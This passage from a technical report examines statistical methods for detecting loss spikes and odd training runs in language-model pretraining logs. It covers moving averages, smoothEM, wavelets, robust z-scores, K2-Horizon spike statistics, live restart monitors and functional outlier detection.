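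A running median barely responds to brief spikes, so subtracting it from the log preserves them. Sen and colleagues simulated a brief signal on a slowly varying baseline. Subtracting a running average left a dip on each side of the signal, while subtracting a running median barely distorted it, provided the window was much wider than the signal. However, subtracting the median can hide a lasting change. *EnergyCal* (2026), a study of loss spikes under a newer family of optimizers, uses the median of the preceding 101 losses as its baseline. If the loss jumps and stays high, the median moves to the new level after 51 steps and the residual nearly disappears. The study therefore also reports the highest training loss and the final validation loss. Methods that estimate the baseline and the spikes separately try to avoid this trade-off.

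### Why no single window suits both

Suppose an event raises the loss by z times the noise for d steps, and a moving average covers n steps. Averaging reduces the noise by a factor of √n. If the window is shorter than the event, it can fit entirely inside, so the average rises by the event's full height, which is z√n times the remaining noise. If the window is longer, the average rises by only d/n of that height, which is z·d/√n times the remaining noise. The first ratio grows with n and the second shrinks, so the best window is as long as the event and gives a ratio of z√d.

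| Window | 1-step spike, z = 15 | 4-step rise, z = 3 | 400-step rise, z = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 15 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 4 steps | 7.5 | 6 | 1 |
| 100 steps | 1.5 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 400 steps | 0.75 | 0.6 | 10 |

With a threshold of 5, the four-step window detects both short events but cannot detect the long one. The 400-step window detects only the long one.

This is an example of a matched filter. If an event has the shape e₁, e₂, … over successive steps, a weighted average lined up with it has a z-score of Σ wⱼeⱼ / (σ√(Σ wⱼ²)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(Σ eⱼ²)/σ, which it reaches when the weights are proportional to the event. A one-step spike is therefore easiest to detect in the raw log. For a drift that started at a known step, the best weights grow steadily from that step on. Because a lasting shift has no end, a longer window always makes it easier to detect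 but delays the alarm.

Lucas and Saccucci found the same pattern in EMA alarms. They set every alarm to average one false alarm per 500 observations, then calculated how long each took to detect a lasting shift. For a shift of half the noise, an alarm on the raw values took 201 observations on average and an EMA with a = 0.05 took about 29. For a shift of four times the noise, the raw alarm took 1.2 and the EMA took 2.7. The EMA's small delay is harmless if the shift lasts, but a one-step spike of that height would be over before the average had risen far enough to trigger the alarm.

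A window that is k times too long or too short reduces z by a factor of √k. This loss grows slowly, so a monitor can cover a wide range of event lengths with a few windows. With windows of 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 steps, every event lasting between 1 and 1,024 steps is within a factor of two of the nearest window, so the monitor keeps at least 71% of the best possible z. But each additional window adds another chance of a false alarm.

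### Delay and the use of future data

A live monitor can use only trailing filters, which use the current step and earlier ones and so take time to respond to a small change. For the shift of 0.006, the EMA with a 50-step half-life reaches a z of 3 after 50 steps and 5 after about 129. A trailing 145-step average, which removes as much noise, reaches 5 after 121 steps. These times describe the average response, and the remaining noise can trigger the alarm somewhat earlier or later.

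A centered filter uses values from both sides of each step. Weights & Biases' running average and Gaussian options work this way, as do the usual Savitzky–Golay filter and the penalized spline. Mulder and colleagues prefer such filters for finished measurements because trailing filters move peaks and change their shapes, while symmetric ones leave them in place.

Centering a moving average does not make detection faster. A centered 145-step average at step 1,000 covers steps 928 to 1,072, the same steps that a trailing average covers at step 1,072. Both filters compute the same number, but the centered one assigns it to an earlier step. In a test on finished logs, a centered filter can therefore appear to raise an alarm at step 1,000, although a live monitor using that filter could not have raised it before step 1,072.

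Centering can also reverse the apparent order of events. If the loss and the gradient norm both jump at step 1,000, a centered 145-step average of the norm starts to rise at step 928. Plotted next to the raw loss, the norm would seem to rise 72 steps before the loss does. Anyone testing whether one metric predicts another should therefore use trailing filters, or none.

A penalized spline uses the whole log, so each new value slightly changes the earlier part of the curve, with the largest revisions near the end. If people will need to check a monitor's alarms later, the monitor should record the estimate it had at each step.

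### Which copy an alarm reads

Smoothing can reveal slow problems that raw logs hide. *Mechanism-Driven Monitors for Preemptive Detection of LLM Training Instability* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a training run can continue for thousands of steps after a fault has destabilized it while the loss and gradient norm still look normal. If those metrics shift slightly, averaging may be the only way to see it.

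People also read smoothed charts better in some cases. Rong and Bailis (2017), in *ASAP*, tested an automatic smoother on charts of taxi rides, server loads and similar data. Compared with raw charts, the smoothed charts improved people's accuracy in finding long-term deviations by up to 38.4% and cut their response times by up to 44.3%. In hourly taxi data from New York, daily ups and downs hid a week-long dip at Thanksgiving. A weekly average showed the dip, while a monthly average hid it, as the matched-filter argument predicts.

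Rong and Bailis protect spikes by choosing the moving average that gives the smoothest line without lowering the kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variation comes from a few extreme values (3 for a normal distribution). If 999 values are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and one value is 10, the kurtosis is about 54. A ten-step average would lower it to about 8, so their method leaves this series unsmoothed. But the method applies a single moving average to the whole chart, so on a log with both a tall spike and a slow drift, the spike would probably prevent the smoothing that the drift requires.

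An alarm can use both the raw log and smoothed copies of it. Lucas and Saccucci recommend a combined scheme, which goes off if either the EMA or the latest raw value crosses its limit. For their example of one false alarm per 500 observations, they suggest a raw limit of 4 to 4.5 times the noise. The K2-Horizon spike would cross this limit immediately, and the EMA would still detect the small shift. A training run would need higher limits, because one false alarm per 500 steps amounts to 900 over 450,000 steps.

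An alarm that uses raw values can still miss spikes if its rule excludes them. Lucas and Saccucci also describe a variant that goes off only after two extreme values in a row. They advise against using it routinely, because outliers are a sign of a problem. The K2 Team's loss monitor checks the loss at every step, but it restarts training only if ten consecutive losses exceed 0.97 and at least one exceeds 1.2. A looser test, which only sends a notification, uses windows of five steps. Neither would detect the one-step spike of 1.07. That is sensible for deciding when to rewind a run, but a safety monitor for brief events would need a different rule.

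Weights & Biases' *Automation events and scopes* describes alerts that test the average, minimum or maximum of the most recent logged values, five by default. Suppose an engineer sets the limit at 0.95 and the loss jumps from 0.89 to 1.07 for one step. An alert on the maximum would fire, but an alert on the average would not, because the average is only 0.926. An alert on the minimum would fire only if all five values exceeded 0.95. If the software logs only every tenth step, those five values span more than 40 steps.

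Whether to smooth also matters when developers publish a chart as evidence. The *Kimi K2* (2025) report says that a trillion-parameter model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. A smoothed curve could not have supported this claim, because smoothing can hide a spike. The report's chart shows the loss at every step, "without smoothing or sub-sampling".

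## Separating the baseline from the spikes

Subtracting a smooth curve from the logged values leaves the spikes in the residual, but only if the curve doesn't follow them. A tall spike pulls an ordinary smoother upward, so the spike looks too small and the healthy steps around it look too low. Some methods avoid this by estimating the baseline and a list of spikes together.

Even small spikes that recede at once belong on the list. When Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao injected hardware faults into the part of each step that computes the model's predictions, the training loss occasionally jumped a little and immediately returned to its previous level. An investigator could not distinguish these jumps from ordinary training by the loss alone, but could use a list of them to choose which steps to check for stronger evidence.

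### smoothEM

Dang, Cremona and Chiaromonte (2023), in *smoothEM*, write each value in a series as

y(t) = f(t) + μ·s(t) + ε(t).

Here f is the smooth baseline, s(t) is 1 during a spike and 0 otherwise, μ is the height of the spikes, and ε is normally distributed noise of size σ. If the baseline were known, it would be easy to pick out the spikes. If the spikes were known, it would be easy to fit the baseline to the remaining points. Since neither is known, smoothEM starts with a rough guess and improves it:

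1. Fit a penalized spline to all the data at each of many smoothness settings, and compute the residuals.
2. At each setting, provisionally label the largest residuals as spikes, up to half of all points. One way is to sort the residuals and cut at the widest gap.
3. Refit each spline without the labeled points, and recompute the residuals for every point.
4. Run the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm on these residuals to estimate how common and how tall the spikes are, how large the noise is, and how likely each point is to be a spike.
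5. Choose the smoothness setting that best explains the data without overfitting.
6. Fit the final baseline at that setting, using only the points that EM did not label as spikes.

EM itself alternates between two calculations. Let α be the share of ordinary points and φ the normal density with standard deviation σ. Given current estimates of α, μ and σ, the probability that a point with residual r belongs to a spike is

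P = (1 − α)φ(r − μ) / [αφ(r) + (1 − α)φ(r − μ)].

EM then re-estimates α, μ and σ, counting each point toward the spike group in proportion to P, and repeats until the estimates settle. For example, suppose 1% of steps are spikes, spikes are 0.12 high, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.012. A residual of 0.060 is halfway between the two groups, so the probability that it is a spike stays at 1%. The probability is 60% for a residual of 0.066 and 99.6% for one of 0.072.

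Trying many smoothness settings is necessary because the usual way of choosing one fails here. Cross-validation hides some of the points and picks the setting that predicts them best. Tall spikes dominate the prediction errors, so cross-validation favors a wiggly curve that chases them. The likelihood in step 5 has a similar weakness, since a curve through nearly every point leaves tiny residuals and looks like an excellent fit. Dang and colleagues therefore nudge the ordinary points at random, refit the curve and measure how far it moves. (Their published formula adds this overfitting score to the likelihood, but it would have to be subtracted to discourage overfitting.)

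The method works only if the spikes are large compared with the noise and make up less than half of the data. The spikes should also be spread out, because a dense cluster pulls the first spline toward it. A jagged baseline makes this worse, because a curve flexible enough to follow the baseline can also follow the spikes.

Dang and colleagues tested smoothEM on simulated curves of 200 to 2,000 points, with spikes at 2% to 20% of the points and heights from 1.2 to 12 times the noise. On the longer curves it missed few spikes at least six times the noise, and it performed about as well when the spikes came in clusters. It labeled at most 2% of ordinary points as spikes in any setting. A 2% rate is good for a curve of 500 points, but in a 210,000-step log it would produce about 4,200 false spikes.

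Training logs also differ from these simulations in that their spikes are usually much rarer than 2% of steps, which makes EM slower. In one example, the theoretical bound on the estimation error takes about 33 rounds to shrink tenfold when 40% of points are spikes and about 109 rounds when 10% are. Spike heights in training logs also vary enormously. Dang and colleagues' version for varying heights assumes that they follow a normal distribution, which fits poorly if most spikes are 20 times the noise and a few are hundreds of times larger than it. smoothEM is therefore better suited to short curves with many similar spikes than to a whole pretraining log.

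### Adaptive smoothing and wavelets

Adaptive smoothing tends to make spikes harder to find. Wang, Du and Shen (2013), in *Smoothing splines with varying smoothing parameter*, let the penalty on bending change along the curve, so that the curve can be stiff in one place and flexible in another. This helps the curve fit an uneven signal accurately, but the method also lowers the penalty around a spike to fit it better. The spike then becomes part of the baseline, and the residual shrinks.

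Dang and colleagues compared how well adaptive smoothing and smoothEM estimate a slowly varying baseline, using curves of 500 points with spikes at 10% of the points. With spikes six times the noise, the error in the estimated baseline was 0.71 for adaptive smoothing and 0.01 for smoothEM. Doubling the height of the spikes raised adaptive smoothing's error to 2.65 and left smoothEM's unchanged. SmoothEM often misclassified the smallest spikes, which were 2.4 times the noise, and adaptive smoothing did better in most of those tests.

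Wavelet thresholding compares neighboring blocks of the log at many lengths and keeps only the large differences. Antoniadis (2007), in *Wavelet methods in statistics*, describes three steps: transform the data into wavelet coefficients, shrink or remove the small ones, and transform back. For the simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet, each coefficient compares the two halves of a block of L steps:

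d = (sum of one half − sum of the other half) / √L.

Dividing by √L gives every coefficient the same noise as a single step. *De-Noising by Soft-Thresholding* (Donoho, 1995) uses a threshold of essentially σ√(2 ln n) for a log of n steps with noise σ. For 262,144 steps and noise of 0.012, the threshold is 0.060, or five times the noise.

The one-step K2-Horizon spike of 0.18 produces coefficients of 0.127, 0.090 and 0.064 in blocks of two, four and eight steps. The coefficients for longer blocks all fall below the threshold. Hard thresholding, which leaves the surviving coefficients unchanged, would restore the spike at 0.158 and add a false dip of 0.022 at each of the other seven steps in its eight-step block. Soft thresholding also subtracts the threshold from every surviving coefficient, so it would restore the spike at only 0.064. Antoniadis criticizes soft thresholding for this bias,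 which affects even coefficients far above the noise.

Donoho accepted some loss of signal to avoid false structure. Methods that only minimize the average error leave small bumps in the curve, and scientists may mistake these for discoveries. With Donoho's threshold, the chance that pure noise produces any bump approaches zero as the log gets longer. For 262,144 steps of independent, normally distributed noise, the chance is still about one in seven.

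Wavelets can preserve both spikes and lasting shifts. A shift of 0.006, half the noise level, gives a coefficient of 0.068 if it falls in the middle of a 512-step block. But the result depends on where the blocks begin. A two-step rise of 0.072 partly survives if it fills one half of a four-step block. If it starts one step later, no coefficient exceeds 0.051 and the rise disappears. Antoniadis describes a remedy called cycle spinning, which repeats the procedure for every possible starting point and averages the results. Common implementations also treat the series as a loop. Training loss starts high and ends low, so joining the ends creates a large false jump next to the newest data, which matters most for live monitoring.

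smoothEM has no separate term for a level shift, but other methods do. Pelagatti, Maranzano and Gatto Ronchieri (2026), in *Smoothing splines with some discontinuities*, let a smoothing spline stretch the gap between two neighboring points before it calculates the penalty for bending. The cost of a jump falls roughly with the cube of the gap, so stretching a gap tenfold makes the jump about a thousand times cheaper. A limited budget for stretching forces the method to spend it where the data jump, and the stretched gaps give the positions of the shifts. In simulations it reconstructed curves more accurately than an existing spline method for jumps, but it raised more false alarms. For a monitor that investigates every reported shift, the more accurate curve may not be worth the extra alarms.

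### The robust z-score

The K2 Team used a simpler method, a local z-score that *K2-V2* introduced and *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) applied to six models. For the loss y at step t, it works as follows:

1. Take a trailing window covering the most recent 1% of the run's planned length.
2. Compute the median loss m(t) in that window. This is the baseline.
3. For each step s in the window, compute |y(s) − m(s)|, the distance between the loss and the baseline at that step. The median of these distances is the median absolute deviation, MAD(t).
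4. Compute z(t) = (y(t) − m(t)) / (1.4826 × MAD(t)).

The factor 1.4826 converts the MAD into a standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the center, so the MAD is 0.6745σ, and σ is 1/0.6745 = 1.4826 times the MAD. A MAD of 0.0081 gives the fluctuation of 0.012, so the one-step spike of 0.18 has a z of 15.

A spike episode begins at the first step with z above 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row. Using a lower limit for the end keeps a single fluctuating spike from counting as several. If z goes 1, 7, 3, 1, 1, 4, 1, 1, 1, there is only one episode, because the 4 restarts the count of steps below 2. If the noise were normal and independent, a threshold of 5 would produce less than one false episode per million steps.

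Unlike smoothEM, this method makes no assumption about how tall spikes are or whether they resemble each other. It also needs no future data, so a monitor could run it during training. It leaves the raw losses unchanged and adds a list of episodes, each with a start, an end and a peak.

### Spikes in the K2-Horizon runs

When a training run resumes from checkpoints, its history consists of the accepted trajectory, which is the steps that led to the final model, and the erased branches, which are the steps that engineers abandoned. *K2-Horizon* counts episodes in both. It defines a restart as resuming from the latest checkpoint and a rollback as resuming from an earlier one.

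| Model | Steps | Accepted episodes | Erased episodes | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

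In phase 1 of the 375B run, half of the accepted episodes lasted four steps or fewer. The median episode peaked at a z of about 17, but the largest reached about 950. If the usual fluctuation was 0.012 at that point, the loss rose by about 11.4, to around 12.3. Guessing uniformly among the model's 250,624 possible tokens gives a loss of 12.4, so the training that produced the final model seems to include a moment when the model predicted text about as badly as an untrained one.

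The text in the batches cannot fully explain the spikes. The 7B and 32B models saw the same batches at every step, yet the 7B model had four times as many accepted episodes. The 3.7B and 36B models also shared batches with each other, and had 225 and 30 accepted episodes, respectively. All four runs were the same length, so the z-score used the same window for each.

In *K2-V2*, the K2 Team's previous model, the vast majority of spikes fell in the first 40% of training. In the later runs that kept the learning rate constant, only 43% to 67% did. The 0.9B model, whose learning rate declined, had 91% of its episodes in that part of the run. The K2 Team suspects that a high learning rate late in training allows spikes to continue.

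### Why discarded branches belong in the record

A log that kept only the accepted trajectory would omit 184 of the 267 episodes (69%) in phase 1 of the 375B run. It would make training look much more stable than it was, because engineers had discarded many of the worst stretches.

The erased branches also contain evidence about the causes of spikes. Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and training resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500. According to *K2-Horizon*, six of the next ten attempts reached step 199,538, and in five of those six the loss spiked within the next few steps. The K2 Team then went back to step 196,000, and the replay got past the steps where the loss had spiked. More spikes followed a little later. Training resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times, but it got past the later spikes only after a rollback to step 200,000.

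A single spike could be chance, but a spike that recurs at nearly the same step is reproducible, so an engineer can replay it, record extra measurements and change one thing at a time. Rolling back further helped, which suggests that the state saved in the checkpoint contributed to the problem. The accepted trajectory would include none of these failed attempts.

Replays also inflate the counts, because a spike counts again each time a replay reaches it. The 184 erased episodes therefore represent fewer than 184 separate problems. A useful record would give every branch an identifier and report both how many episodes occurred and how many distinct places they began in.

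Engineers sometimes change the run when they resume it, and the record should include those changes too. *COPUS* reports that PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, had roughly 20 spikes. Its developers restarted from about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it. The skipped batch may be the most interesting text in the run for a safety investigation, but the accepted trajectory does not include it. The developers of another model, OPT, lowered the learning rate before restarting, which changes the expected loss from then on.

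The K2 Team scores an erased branch against the median and median absolute deviation of the accepted trajectory at the same steps, so that a long excursion doesn't become its own baseline. This works only after engineers know which branch they will keep.

### The live monitor

The K2 Team's live monitor uses fixed thresholds, not the z-score, to decide when to interrupt training. Every 30 minutes, it reads the last 35 minutes of the log. If it finds ten consecutive losses above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2, it restarts the run from the last checkpoint at or before the first of those ten steps. For example, if the ten steps begin at step 199,538, the run resumes from step 199,500. Five consecutive losses above 0.95, with at least one above 0.99, trigger only a notification.

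*K2-V2* explains that requiring every loss in the window to be high filters out brief fluctuations, and that requiring one very high loss filters out stable plateaus. The monitor therefore ignores spikes shorter than ten steps, including at least half of the accepted episodes in phase 1. It would also ignore a loss that rose from 0.89 to 1.10 and stayed there. It never triggers on sudden drops in the loss, and it reads no other metric.

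The K2 Team also deliberately set no limit on how often the monitor can resume from the same checkpoint, so that repeated failures at one step would draw an engineer's attention. A safety monitor can respond to a brief spike in ways that take less compute than rewinding the run, such as saving a checkpoint and the batch for later inspection.

The right fixed threshold also depends on the data. The loss averaged 0.88 at the end of phase 1, so 0.97 was well above normal. On the new data mixture of phase 2, the loss started at about 1.10, fell to 1.01 by step 50,000, and averaged 0.98 over the final 1,000 steps. With the old thresholds, ordinary training would have met the ten-step condition for most of this phase. A single loss above 1.2 could then have caused a restart, and the looser test would have sent notifications almost continuously.

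Later stages would have caused the opposite problem. In the last stage of mid-training, which followed the two main phases and used more carefully selected data, the loss fell from 0.45 to 0.41. The loss would have had to more than double for ten steps to trigger the old restart test. The K2 Team therefore warns that engineers must retune the thresholds whenever the loss range shifts.

A relative threshold needs less retuning. *SOLAR* (2026), a system that adjusts the learning rate during training, abandons an experiment and restores a safe checkpoint when the loss exceeds a fixed multiple of its exponential moving average. With a multiple of 1.3, for example, the limit would be 1.14 at an average loss of 0.88 and 0.59 at an average of 0.45. However, the multiple doesn't change with the size of the noise. At an average loss of 0.88 and noise of 0.012, the loss would have to rise above the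 average by 22 times the noise to reach the limit. The z-score adapts to both the level of the loss and the noise.

### Where the z-score fails

The z-score's baseline is a running median, so it moves to a new level once that level fills more than half of the window. Suppose the window is 2,100 steps, or 1% of phase 1, and the loss jumps from 0.89 to 0.99 and stays there. At first z is about 8. As high losses fill the window, they raise both the median and the MAD, so z falls to about 5.5 after 525 steps and 3.6 after 840. After roughly 1,000 steps, z drops below 2 and the episode ends. The list would contain a spike of about 1,000 steps, although the loss never came back down.

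The shift also hides later spikes, because the large distances recorded before the median caught up remain in the MAD's window. Between about 1,000 and 2,100 steps after the shift, the estimated fluctuation would be around five times its true value, so a one-step spike of 0.18 would score only about 3 instead of its usual 15.

Dang and colleagues found a similar effect when they applied smoothEM to a record of American heat waves from 1910 to 2015. The method detected the extreme summer of 1936 but only one spike in recent decades. The baseline had risen, so values that would have counted as spikes in the 1950s had become ordinary. A monitor can guard against this by freezing the baseline while an episode is open, or by also comparing the loss with a much older baseline. When engineers change the data on purpose, they should start a new baseline at that step.

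A rapidly falling loss causes another problem, because a trailing median lags behind it. If the loss falls by 0.0001 per step, the median of a 2,100-step window is about 0.105 too high. Every loss in the window is then about 0.105 below its own baseline, so the MAD is also about 0.105 instead of 0.0081. A spike would have to rise almost 0.9 above the loss's underlying trend to reach a z of 5, compared with 0.06 on a flat stretch. Early spikes are therefore harder to detect, and the counts may understate how concentrated spikes are early in K2-V2's training. Subtracting a fitted trend before computing the median would reduce this problem.

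Setting the window at 1% of each run makes the method behave differently in different runs. The window is 11,000 steps for the four models trained for 1.1 million steps, 6,000 for the 0.9B model and 2,100 for phase 1 of the 375B run, if the K2 Team treated that phase as a separate run. In the 375B run, a rise lasting 3,000 steps would become the baseline about a third of the way through, once it filled half the window. In the 7B run, the same rise would never fill half the window, so it would remain an anomaly throughout. But a longer window also makes the baseline lag further behind a falling loss.

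Very short stages have the opposite problem, because the window holds too few values. The third stage of mid-training lasted 3,500 steps, so a 1% window would hold only 35. A noise estimate from 35 independent values is typically off by about 20%. If it is 20% too low, a loss that is four times the true noise above the baseline scores 5. *K2-Horizon* counts seven episodes in this stage, all with peaks between 5.0 and 5.8. If the window was that short, some of them may be ordinary noise. Using the same number of steps for every run would remove the difference in window length, although runs with larger batches would still have less noise and therefore higher z-scores for the same rise in loss.

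## Treating each run as a curve: functional data analysis and unusual runs

The robust z-score compares each loss with the recent history of the same run, so it cannot flag a run whose values all look normal but whose overall course is odd. To find such a run, an analyst has to compare it with other runs. Functional data analysis, the branch of statistics for comparing whole curves, treats each curve, such as a child's growth record or the motion of a knee during one stride, as one observation.

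### Fitting a smooth curve to each log

Analysts usually begin by writing each log as a weighted sum of K simple curves, the basis functions b₁ to b_K:

x(t) ≈ θ₁b₁(t) + θ₂b₂(t) + … + θ_K b_K(t).

B-splines, a common choice, are smooth, overlapping humps spaced along the time axis. Least squares gives their weights θ, often with an added penalty on bending. Gertheiss and colleagues reproduced a 101-point knee-acceleration curve almost exactly with 30 B-splines. At that density, a 100,000-step log would need about 30,000, which is too many for a short summary, so suppose the analyst uses 100.

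In a least-squares fit, the weights that the fitted values give to their own data points add up to K. With K = 100 and 100,000 steps, they average 0.001, so each step of a spike adds about a thousandth of its height to the fitted curve. A ten-step spike of 0.18 becomes a bump of 0.0018, and a one-step spike a bump of 0.00018. If the log has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.012, the fitted curve has a standard deviation of about 0.00038. The ten-step bump therefore has a z-score of 4.7 and the one-step bump 0.5, compared with 15 for each step of the raw spikes.

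A penalty on bending flattens the spike further. If the penalty makes the fit no more flexible than one with 30 unpenalized functions, the ten-step bump is 0.0005 high.

### What many runs have in common

Once each run is a curve, the analyst can average the runs at every step to get a mean curve μ(t), then describe how individual runs differ from it:

xᵢ(t) = μ(t) + ξᵢ₁ψ₁(t) + ξᵢ₂ψ₂(t) + …

The curves ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on are the functional principal components. The first accounts for the most variation between runs, and each later one accounts for as much as possible of what remains. The score ξᵢ₁ is the amount of the first component in run i. In the knee data, four components accounted for about 83% of the variation, so four scores could replace 101 measurements.

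Components can reveal a run whose loss follows an unusual course. In the earlier example of ten runs, the tenth run's loss fell from the top of the range (3.1 at step 1,000) to the bottom (1.9 at step 10,000), while the other nine kept their order. For these two steps alone, the first component is the overall level and the second is the tilt. The tenth run has an average level, but it is the only run with any tilt.

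Analysts normally keep only the leading components, for example enough to cover 95% of the variation. If the nine healthy runs are evenly spaced, tilt accounts for 19% of the variation, so the analyst would keep it. With 99 healthy runs spread over the same range, tilt accounts for only 3%, and the analyst would discard the one pattern that distinguishes the odd run.

A spike is even less likely to be retained. Suppose 100 runs of 100,000 steps differ in level by about 0.02, and one has a ten-step spike of 0.18. The spike contributes about 0.3 to the sum of squared deviations, or 0.008%, while the differences in level contribute about 4,000. Some outlier plots discard even more because they use only the first two scores, which left out 38% of the variation in Gertheiss and colleagues' knee example.

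One remedy is to examine what the components leave out. Arribas-Gil and Romo (2013), in *Shape Outlier Detection and Visualization for Functional Data*, describe a test that sums the squared differences between each curve and its reconstruction from a few components. The test would easily find the tilted run after the tilt component had been dropped. On raw values, the ten-step spike would raise the sum by about five times its usual fluctuation, but a one-step spike would raise it by only half the usual fluctuation. A run with noise just 1.1% larger than the others' would score as high as the run with the ten-step spike.

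Odd runs can also distort the mean and the components themselves. Gervini (2009), in *Detecting and Handling Outlying Trajectories in Irregularly Sampled Functional Datasets*, gives each curve the weight

(ν + m) / (ν + s),

where m is the number of measurements, s is the curve's squared distance from the expected course, scaled by normal variation, and ν sets how strict the method is. With ν = 1 and 48 measurements, a typical curve has an s of about 48 and a weight of 1. A curve with an s of 480 has a weight of about 0.1. Gervini used the method on 35 weekdays of internet traffic at a university, which included one day with unusually little traffic and another on which traffic peaked early. Such curves, Gervini argues, often deserve closer study and should not simply be thrown away.

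Some analyses discard unusual curves. *Different PCA approaches for vector functional time series* (2024), which studies electronic memory devices, removes 7% of the recorded cycles as possible outliers before computing the principal components. That may be reasonable for modeling normal operation, but in safety monitoring it would remove the runs the monitor is meant to detect.

### Ranking curves from the center outward

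Statisticians distinguish several kinds of outlying curve. A magnitude outlier lies outside the usual range for some or all of its length, and is called isolated if it does so only briefly, like a spike. A shape outlier follows a different course from the other curves, though its values may all be within the usual range.

To find outliers, one can rank curves by functional depth, a measure of how central a curve is among the others. A popular version, modified band depth, takes every pair of curves and measures how much of the time a given curve lies between them. If a run has rank R among n runs at some step, the share of pairs that enclose it there (counting pairs that include the run itself) is

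2(nR − R² + R − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Averaging this share over all steps gives the run's depth. With 100 runs, the share at a given step is about 0.51 for a run in the middle and 0.02 for the highest or lowest run.

The functional boxplot, which the statisticians Ying Sun and Marc Genton introduced in 2011, turns such a ranking into a test:

1. Rank the curves by depth. The deepest one is the median curve.
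2. Take the deepest half of the curves and shade the area between their highest and lowest values at each step. This is the box.
3. Extend the box upward and downward by 1.5 times its height at each step. The new edges are the fences.
4. Flag every curve that crosses a fence at any step.

### A ten-step spike among 100,000 steps

Suppose 100 runs of 100,000 steps share a baseline and differ only by independent noise of 0.012. One of them also has a ten-step spike of 0.18. During the spike, that run is the highest of all, so its share of enclosing pairs falls from an average of 0.35 to 0.02. Over the whole run, this lowers its depth by only

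(0.35 − 0.02) × 10/100,000 ≈ 0.00003.

Chance alone makes the depths of healthy runs differ by about 0.0005, or 15 times as much. A taller spike would not change the run's depth, because the run already has the highest rank.

A supremum-based measure compares each pair of runs by the largest gap between them at any step, instead of an average. This gap is typically about 0.08 between two healthy runs and about 0.21 between the run with the spike and each of the others. The L∞ depth, defined as 1/(1 + average largest gap), is therefore about 0.93 for a healthy run and 0.83 for the run with the spike, so the run with the spike clearly ranks last.

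Dai, Mrkvička and colleagues (2020) found the same difference in simulations reported in *Functional Outlier Detection and Taxonomy by Sequential Transformations*. They mixed 49 ordinary curves with one that had a short peak, then ranked all 50 from most to least outlying. On average, the curve with the peak ranked 18th by modified band depth and 2nd by L∞ depth.

The choice of depth also changes the boxplot. In the example of 100 runs, the very obvious spike barely changes its run's modified band depth, so that run has a roughly even chance of being in the deepest half. If it is, the box stretches to include the spike, and the boxplot cannot flag it. If it is not, the fences are about 0.11 from the baseline, and the spike crosses one.

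Nagy, Mrkvička and Elías (2024), in *Which depth to use to construct functional boxplots?*, prove that this is a general flaw of averaged depths. Adding an arbitrarily tall spike to the median curve leaves the curve's depth almost unchanged if the spike is narrow enough. The set of all sufficiently deep curves therefore has no upper or lower limit at any step. In their simulations with curves that were jagged, as training logs are, a box meant to hold half of the curves held 75% of them when there were 500 and 94% when there were 5,000.

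They recommend ranking each curve by its most extreme point, with a rule for breaking ties. Narisetty and Nair (2015) developed one such ranking in *Extremal Depth for Functional Data and Applications*. It first compares how much of the time each curve is at the most extreme ranks. This works well for smooth curves but poorly for raw training logs. In the example, noise alone makes each run the highest or lowest of the 100 at about 2,000 steps, give or take 44. The spike adds only about ten more such steps, so a measure for raw logs must account for distance as well as rank.

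Plain distance has a different weakness, because losses fall steeply at the start of training and runs may differ more there than at any later spike. Dai and colleagues also test a measure that divides each deviation by the spread of the curves at that point and keeps the largest result. On a training log, this amounts to the run's highest z-score, with the other runs as the baseline. Narisetty and Nair caution that measures based on extremes penalize a curve for a short departure even if it is typical everywhere else, and that other depth measures may be better for judging overall behavior.

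### Finding an odd course with the outliergram

Arribas-Gil and Romo's outliergram looks for shape outliers by comparing two averages. One is modified band depth. The other, the modified epigraph index, is the average share of curves at or above the given curve, so it measures how low the curve lies overall. If the curves never cross, plotting depth against this index gives an exact parabola. A curve that crosses others falls below the parabola by

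2V / (n(n − 1)),

where V is the variance of its rank over time.

In the example of ten runs, suppose the tenth spends equal time at every rank as it moves from the top to the bottom. Its V is then 8.25 and its gap is 0.18. Each of the other nine runs moves by only one rank, when the tenth crosses it, so their gaps are at most 0.006. The outliergram flags gaps that exceed the third quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the first and third quartiles. Here that limit is about 0.008, far below the tenth run's gap, so the outliergram flags that run even though none of its losses is extreme.

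This rule can miss an oddly shaped curve near the edge of the sample, because a curve there has low depth whatever its shape. The algorithm therefore moves such curves toward the center, one at a time, and tests them again.

Among the growth records of 54 girls, the outliergram flagged two who were among the tallest for part of their childhood but stopped growing early and were in the shortest quarter at 18. Their height at either stage would not have been remarkable by itself. In a comparable training run, the model might learn unusually fast early on and then stall.

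The outliergram cannot replace a spike detector. A ten-step spike changes a run's rank at only 10 of 100,000 steps, so it hardly affects V. Noise also makes runs with similar losses cross constantly, which gives all of them large gaps. Smoothing the logs first helps, since the aim is to find slow differences between runs.

### Centering, rescaling and differencing

Dai and colleagues transform the curves so that shape outliers become magnitude outliers, which a boxplot can detect. They recommend starting with three boxplots: one of the raw curves, one after subtracting each curve's average, and one after also dividing each centered curve by its overall size.

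In the two-step example with ten runs, centering changes the losses of every healthy run to 0.5 and −0.5. The tenth run, which fell from 3.1 to 1.9, becomes 0.6 and −0.6, so it is now outside the usual range at both steps, where before it was inside. Rescaling would hide it again, because all ten runs would then have the same two values. This run has an unusually large fall but an ordinary pattern, and the stage at which a curve first stands out helps to explain which kind of oddity it has.

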